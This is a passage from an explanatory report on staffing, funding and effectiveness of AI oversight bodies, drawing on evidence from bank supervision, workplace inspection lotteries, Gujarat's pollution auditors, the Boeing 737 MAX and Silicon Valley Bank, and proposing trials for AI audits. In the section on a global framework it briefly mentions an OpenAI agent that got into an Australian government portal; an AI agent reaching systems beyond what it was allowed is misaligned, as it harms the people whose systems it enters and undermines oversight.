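These staff numbers cover different kinds of work. The nuclear figure includes researchers, managers and people who oversee uranium plants and radioactive materials in hospitals. The bank figure covers the Federal Reserve's dedicated teams, but not its shared specialists or examiners from other agencies. The aviation staff also license pilots and approve manufacturers, and the count of entities includes neither group. The drugs centre's staff mostly review medicines, while factory inspectors work in another part of the agency. The centre's figure also predates large job cuts in 2025. Perhaps a third of the safeguards staff are inspectors. AISI's figure covers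 technical staff only, and many of them do research.

If there are five leading developers, AISI has about 20 technical staff for each, as many as the Federal Reserve assigned to each of the largest banks. Britain therefore does not look badly short of people to examine frontier models. AISI differs from the Federal Reserve mainly in what it can do when a firm refuses to cooperate.

### Why the numbers differ

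The number of regulated entities explains much of the variation in staff per entity. At 50 staff per entity, America's drug regulator would need 240,000 people for 4,800 factories. It needs only about one per factory because it approves or rejects each medicine before sale and then requires companies to test every batch themselves. Aviation regulators also rely on manufacturers' employees to do many of the required checks on the government's behalf.

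The number of inspectors also depends on how much harm a single entity can cause. One reactor accident can contaminate a region and one bank's collapse can cause a recession, while most repair stations can endanger only the aircraft they service. Public fear probably also helps explain why nuclear plants get more inspectors than their safety record alone would justify.

Oversight takes more work when the technology changes quickly. A reactor runs for decades, so what an inspector learns about it this year will still be useful in ten years. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling about every five months, it will grow more than fivefold between one annual budget and the next. An AI overseer may therefore need more staff in 2027 than in 2026 just to understand what the same five developers' models can do.

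Each official can get more done when there are agreed ways to measure safety. A bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, and a drugs reviewer can compare patients who took a medicine with patients who did not. In both cases, the company does most of the measuring in a standard form and the official checks it. An AI evaluator often has to invent the test and then argue about what the result means.

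A precise measure isn't necessarily a good one, however. China's main standard for generative AI requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a pass rate of at least 90%. Any official can apply this rule, but it measures whether a chatbot avoids forbidden answers. Western governments could also adopt a measure that is easy to check but has little to do with catastrophic risk.

Industry fees let a regulator's budget grow with its workload. A company applying to sell a new medicine in the United States pays over $4 million, so more applications bring more money for reviewers. American nuclear operators pay around $5 million a year for each reactor. If six AI developers split the cost of IFP's $84 million budget equally, each would pay $14 million, a small sum for a company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing models.

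A fee works only if the overseer can make companies pay it. As Schwab and colleagues point out, governments without a frontier developer have to govern models from companies they cannot license or tax. The EU can set conditions for selling in its large market, but Kenya has much less leverage. Countries like Kenya could share the cost of a testing body, or rely on published results from AISI and test only for local concerns, such as how a model behaves in Swahili.

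### When the work outgrows the budget

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an overseer that cannot charge fees. Through its safeguards, it checks that governments are not secretly turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. Inspectors compare a country's records with the material present, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it between visits.

The agency has unusually clear detection targets. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacturing. It aims to detect a diversion of that size within a month if the plutonium could be used in a weapon fairly quickly. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need much more processing. It can calculate from these targets how often inspectors should visit a site, and therefore how many inspectors it needs.

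From the mid-1980s until 2003, member governments held the agency's budget to almost no growth after inflation. In the same period, the agency took on inspections in Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and most of the countries that emerged from the Soviet Union, along with difficult investigations in Iraq and North Korea. In 2003, governments agreed to an increase, most of it for safeguards.

The agency coped partly by asking for voluntary contributions, especially from the United States. These paid for equipment and urgent work but were less dependable than a regular budget. In August 2015, a month after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, the agency's director general warned that the money for monitoring Iran would run out by the end of September. The monitoring cost about €800,000 a month. Governments did provide more, but if a few of them had not, this important inspection work could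 have ended.

The agency also changed how it chose where to inspect. When inspection effort depended mainly on the amount of nuclear material, a large share went to countries such as Japan, Germany and Canada, which had big civilian industries and aroused little suspicion. The agency began to look at each country as a whole and reduced routine inspections where it had found no sign of undeclared activity. This saved effort but was harder to defend than a rule based on quantity. Russia and some other governments complained that giving officials more judgement would let politics influence their choices.

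An AI overseer could face the same problem much faster. Epoch AI projects about 30 very large models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that is right, a body with 100 technical staff would go from about three people per model to one for every two models. It could test only the most worrying models, but without a threshold like the 8-kilogram one, it would struggle to prove that it had chosen them fairly.

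A law could link the overseer's budget to its workload, for example by charging a fee for each new model that needs testing. If legislators insisted on a fixed budget, they could at least require the overseer to publish a list of the tests it had been unable to do, so that they would know about the gaps before an accident happened.

### How far the comparison goes

These sectors are a good guide to overseeing the few frontier developers. At the nuclear ratio of fifty staff per developer, overseeing six developers would take 300 people. At $350,000 each, they would cost $105 million a year, close to Obernolte's figure. Any large government could afford that, and the main difficulty would be hiring the staff.

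The comparison is much less useful for businesses that use AI. OpenAI alone counts 2.5 million business customers, so even aviation's ratio of one official per firm would require 2.5 million officials. Most of these businesses use AI for harmless things, and the hospitals, banks and power companies among them already have regulators who could hire some AI experts.

A country can refuse to let an unsafe aircraft land, but it cannot keep out an AI model once the weights are public, because anyone can copy them. More staff for an AI overseer would therefore help mainly before the weights are released.

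Schwab and colleagues discuss an argument that strict European rules would give other countries little protection, because a developer can sell the same hosted model everywhere and supply the EU's full safety documents only in Europe. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice mostly apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market costs more than making one safer model. Both can be right, since a better safeguard against bioweapons might reach every customer while the report explaining how well it works is supplied only in Europe.

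### The call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The case for an international body is strong, because no country can control copies of an AI system abroad and most cannot compel a frontier developer to do anything.

A year is very little time to build an international agency. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and its statute came into force in July 1957. That agency also had a physical material to count, which AI governance lacks. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, but a chip register would not show what a model could do or who had a copy.

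Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House analysis that is pessimistic about global coordination. It argues that private firms hold the information about what models can do, rivalry between great powers prevents binding commitments, and international institutions cannot enforce their decisions. In its view, governments will coordinate properly only after a cross-border crisis, and only by building on existing institutions. The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government portal crossed a border, but the damage was small and most governments could treat it as another country's problem.

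A narrower agreement within a year looks possible. Testing bodies from several countries already belong to an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. Governments could give it a small permanent staff, a common form for incident reports, and a contact in each country who can be reached at any hour. They could also agree to tell each other within days when one of them finds a dangerous ability in a model. None of this needs a treaty, and Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps in their own laws before they agree on which AI capabilities to ban.

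Such a network still could not stop a model. It would have the safeguards agency's limits without its right to inspect, so its findings would matter only where a national authority had the power to act on them. Members should also agree at the start on how to fund it. If each contributed a fixed sum, the network could within a few years have to ask a few rich governments, or the AI companies themselves, for money to keep testing.

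## Whether more inspection reduces harm

Employing three hundred officials to oversee six AI developers would be well worth the money if they prevented a disaster, but not if they changed nothing. Supporters of larger oversight bodies mostly assume that more oversight reduces harm. Sceptics suspect that officials will miss the important problem, or see it and do nothing. Nobody has yet tested whether more oversight reduces harm from AI, but economists have tested its effect in several other industries.

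Simple comparisons between firms that are inspected more and less often are misleading because inspectors go where they expect trouble. The most inspected firms may therefore have the worst records, even if every visit does some good. The most convincing studies use cases where a lottery or an event unrelated to risk determined how much oversight each firm got.

### Banks with more and fewer supervisors

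In September 1983, the office that supervised savings institutions in five American states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 quit rather than relocate. That left two field supervisors to watch almost 500 institutions. Because the move had nothing to do with the institutions' finances, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) uses it as a natural experiment. The paper compares about 170 federally chartered institutions in the region with institutions elsewhere under the same rules.

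The institutions that had lost their supervisors put more money into risky property investments, such as loans to developers. By the end of 1985, the share of their assets in these investments was over seven percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The institutions also grew 15% to 21% faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look healthier. In early 1986, other districts agreed to send 250 staff for a six-week inspection campaign, and the extra risk-taking stopped growing.

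Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. Keeping the 37 people who quit would have cost $7.4 million over two years, assuming $100,000 a year for each.

Although the region included Texas, falling oil prices probably don't explain the rise in risk-taking. Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which depended much on oil. They did not find it among similar commercial banks in the region, which had a different supervisor. The estimate of 24 failures is less certain than the rise in risk-taking, because it relies on how often risky institutions failed in other regions.

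The supervisors who left could judge whether a loan was sound and press a board to change its practices. The savings industry also had separate examiners, who did not leave in such numbers. They checked the accounts for technical violations but could not question the value of a loan or demand a correction. Although examinations also fell by 28% and many became part-day visits, the study is better evidence for the value of judgement and authority than for the value of frequent visits.

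Losing nearly all the supervisors is also an extreme case. A government deciding whether to assign 20 or 24 people to a developer would learn more from *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016). Each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts supervises its largest banks most closely, so a bank among the largest in one district gets more attention than a similar bank in a district with bigger ones. Hirtle and colleagues matched such banks and found that the ones with more attention had 15% to 25% lower rates of non-performing loans, with about the same profits and growth. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings. However, Hirtle and colleagues could not fully rule out that being one of the largest banks in a district may bring other advantages.

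*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, by Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), estimates that when supervisors double the hours they spend on a bank, its chance of failing or receiving a failing supervisory grade in the following year drops from 5.3% to about 3%. For the riskiest banks, the estimated drop is eight percentage points.

The same study suggests that supervising a bank that is 10% larger takes only about 6% more work. If that held over a wide range, a bank ten times as large would need about four times the work. In practice, the Federal Reserve's hours rise in proportion to a bank's size, because supervisors care much more about the failure of a large bank. After the 2008 financial crisis, they moved even more of their effort to large banks. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, this made large banks safer but increased the risk at small ones by more, so the average risk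 rose. An AI agency that moved staff from hospitals to frontier developers might face a similar trade-off. The move could still be right if a failure at a developer would be far worse than one at a hospital.

### Random inspections of workplaces

California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces that had a random inspection with 409 similar, eligible ones that did not. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no damage to sales, employment or the firms' survival.

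The same three researchers later studied a much larger federal programme, which used a lottery to decide which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

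The federal estimate is probably a better guide than the Californian one because the sample was so much larger. It may be slightly too low, since about a quarter of the workplaces that were not selected in the lottery had an inspection within the next three years anyway. A 3% reduction is small, but each inspection seems to have prevented 0.8 serious injuries and cost the agency about $3,400, or $4,250 per injury, not counting what employers spent on removing hazards.

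### Letting inspectors choose

Extra inspections did even less in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator at 960 factories. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group, but required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random within that group. Those factories complied only slightly better than the rest.

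The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose. When the regulator decided which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the trial data, so it is less direct than the finding that doubling the visits achieved little.

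The trial supports giving inspectors discretion, even though discretion makes capture harder to detect. But the regulator had poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues think better monitoring would have reduced emissions. An overseer in this position might do better to install a chimney sensor than to hire another inspector.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat also requires its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the regulator. An audit firm could not stay with one factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But the factories chose and paid the auditors, and often paid them less than it would cost to take the measurements honestly.

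Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year trial with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had independent engineers repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
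- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, often just below it. The changes cut these false reports by 80%. Some firms audited factories under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so the trial did not succeed merely by attracting better auditors.

The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount, and the dirtiest factories improved most. The regulator punished extreme violations most harshly and could close a factory or cut off its electricity, so these factories had good reason to improve. Honest audits might have changed little if the regulator had not acted on them.

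Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each of the four changes contributed, and they warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. But theirs is the most relevant trial for AI audits, because under the Illinois law and the White House pact the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. In Gujarat, rotating auditors and threatening them with the loss of their licences were not enough to make audits accurate.

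### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further than Gujarat by authorising Boeing engineers to approve parts of their own company's designs on the government's behalf. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that did this work, and roughly 40 officials oversaw them.

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its flight control software, MCAS, could push the nose down because of a fault in a single sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

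The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an inquiry by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and news of the change did not reach everyone who needed it. A September 2020 report by the House transportation committee described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and called the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew of the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

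Delegation cannot be the whole explanation. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, and American passenger airlines went from early 2009 until after the first MAX crash without a fatal crash of their own. The FAA also made a serious mistake after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

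AI developers also do most of their own safety testing, and they often change a model after the first tests. A developer might give a model new tools or let it run unsupervised for longer, much as Boeing gave MCAS more control over the aircraft. An overseer could require the developer to report such changes before release and say which earlier tests no longer apply. It could also give the developer's test staff a protected way to report bad results directly to officials.

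### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors knew about many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but admitted that its own supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses and had done too little about those they found. Supervisors began preparing an enforcement agreement in August 2022 and were still working on it when the bank collapsed.

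Congress's watchdog also found that regulators had identified numerous concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018 but issued no enforcement actions, according to Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in '23 may rest* (2024). The watchdog suggested that the Federal Reserve's procedures for escalating a minor concern to an enforcement action may have caused some of the delay.

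The Federal Reserve has since started another review, which its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* page says will allow a more objective evaluation. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) objects that the government has already reviewed the failure at least three times and that the new reviewer has reportedly asked for two extensions. The Federal Reserve hired the reviewer, a consulting firm, to evaluate the Federal Reserve's own work, which somewhat weakens the review's claim to independence.

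Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, provide better evidence than one famous failure can of how often supervisors hesitate and whether acting sooner would help. Using confidential records from 2000 to 2023, they found that supervisors' ratings predicted most bank failures accurately within a year. They also studied banks examined alternately by state officials and federal ones, who tend to be stricter. Whether one of these banks had a strict examiner at the start of the 2008 crisis was largely a matter of chance.

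Strict supervision raised a bank's chance of closing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, when the average chance was 3.4%. Strictly supervised banks closed about a year sooner, and their failures cost the deposit insurer less. But strict supervision also reduced lending, even for types of loan with relatively low default rates. Correia and colleagues therefore see a trade-off between cheaper failures and more lending.

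### What applies to AI

The evidence on auditors probably applies best to AI, because their conflict of interest does not depend on the technology. Checking an auditor's work may be easier for AI than for pollution. The water leaving a factory changes from week to week, but an overseer can run the same test on the same version of a model, repeating it enough times to allow for random variation in the answers. The harder problem is finding enough qualified auditors who do not also depend on the developers for other work.

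The value of letting officials choose their targets is less certain. Pollution inspectors in Gujarat had years of experience with the same kinds of factory, whereas an official inspecting AI systems may have had only a few months with a model that its developer is about to replace. Officials should still choose most of their targets, but they should pick some at random to find out what they are missing. If they found serious problems as often in random inspections as in chosen ones, their choices would be no better than chance.

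The effect sizes from workplace inspections do not apply to AI. A saw guard ordered by an inspector may protect workers for years, but a fix to one AI model may not be kept in the next. Workplace injuries are also common enough to count, and a 3% fall in them is almost no evidence about whether the same effort would prevent a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

The inspectors in these studies could also punish firms, or reported to someone who could, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart cannot punish firms. They may still reduce harm by warning developers and the public, but the studies of banks and factories are not evidence that they do. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had such powers and the bank still failed, so giving an AI overseer the right to issue orders would not be enough by itself. A deadline might help. For example, any serious finding still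 open after 30 days could go to a senior official, who would have to order a fix or publish a reason for waiting.

### A trial for AI oversight

Researchers could run a useful trial in hospitals, which are far more numerous than frontier developers. An agency could randomly divide hospitals that use AI into three groups. The first would get ordinary oversight. In the second, inspectors would make extra visits to hospitals chosen at random. In the third, they would make the same number of extra visits but choose the hospitals themselves. Independent doctors would then review a random sample of patient records for serious AI errors. The trial couldn't rely on the inspectors' own counts, because more visits would uncover more errors even if care was getting safer.

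Suppose each hospital's sample contains an average of ten serious errors a year. If hospitals differed only by chance, the trial would need about 150 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in errors, and about 1,700 to have the same chance of detecting a 3% reduction. Real hospitals also differ for other reasons, so the true numbers would be higher. A small trial that found no reduction would therefore be weak evidence that inspections do not work.

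An agency without enough inspectors has to leave some hospitals without extra visits, and a lottery is a fair way to choose which ones, though some legislators would dislike leaving any out on purpose. America's workplace safety agency was already using a lottery when researchers came to study it.

A second trial could copy the one in Gujarat. Half the companies that volunteered for an AI audit would choose their own auditor, and the other half would be assigned one at random, paid from a common fund. Independent testers would repeat a fifth of the tests in both groups and count how many reported passes were really failures. California could recruit companies through its voluntary scheme once it has designated enough verification organisations. Volunteers are probably more careful than average, so the trial might understate how common dishonest auditing is elsewhere.

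There are too few frontier developers for a trial of increased inspection, and major disasters are too rare to use as a measure of its effect. An overseer could instead assign examiners to new models at random and record how strict each examiner was. Researchers could later compare how quickly developers fixed the problems that strict and lenient examiners had found. With 30 large models a year, researchers could detect only a big difference at first, but random assignment would cost almost nothing.
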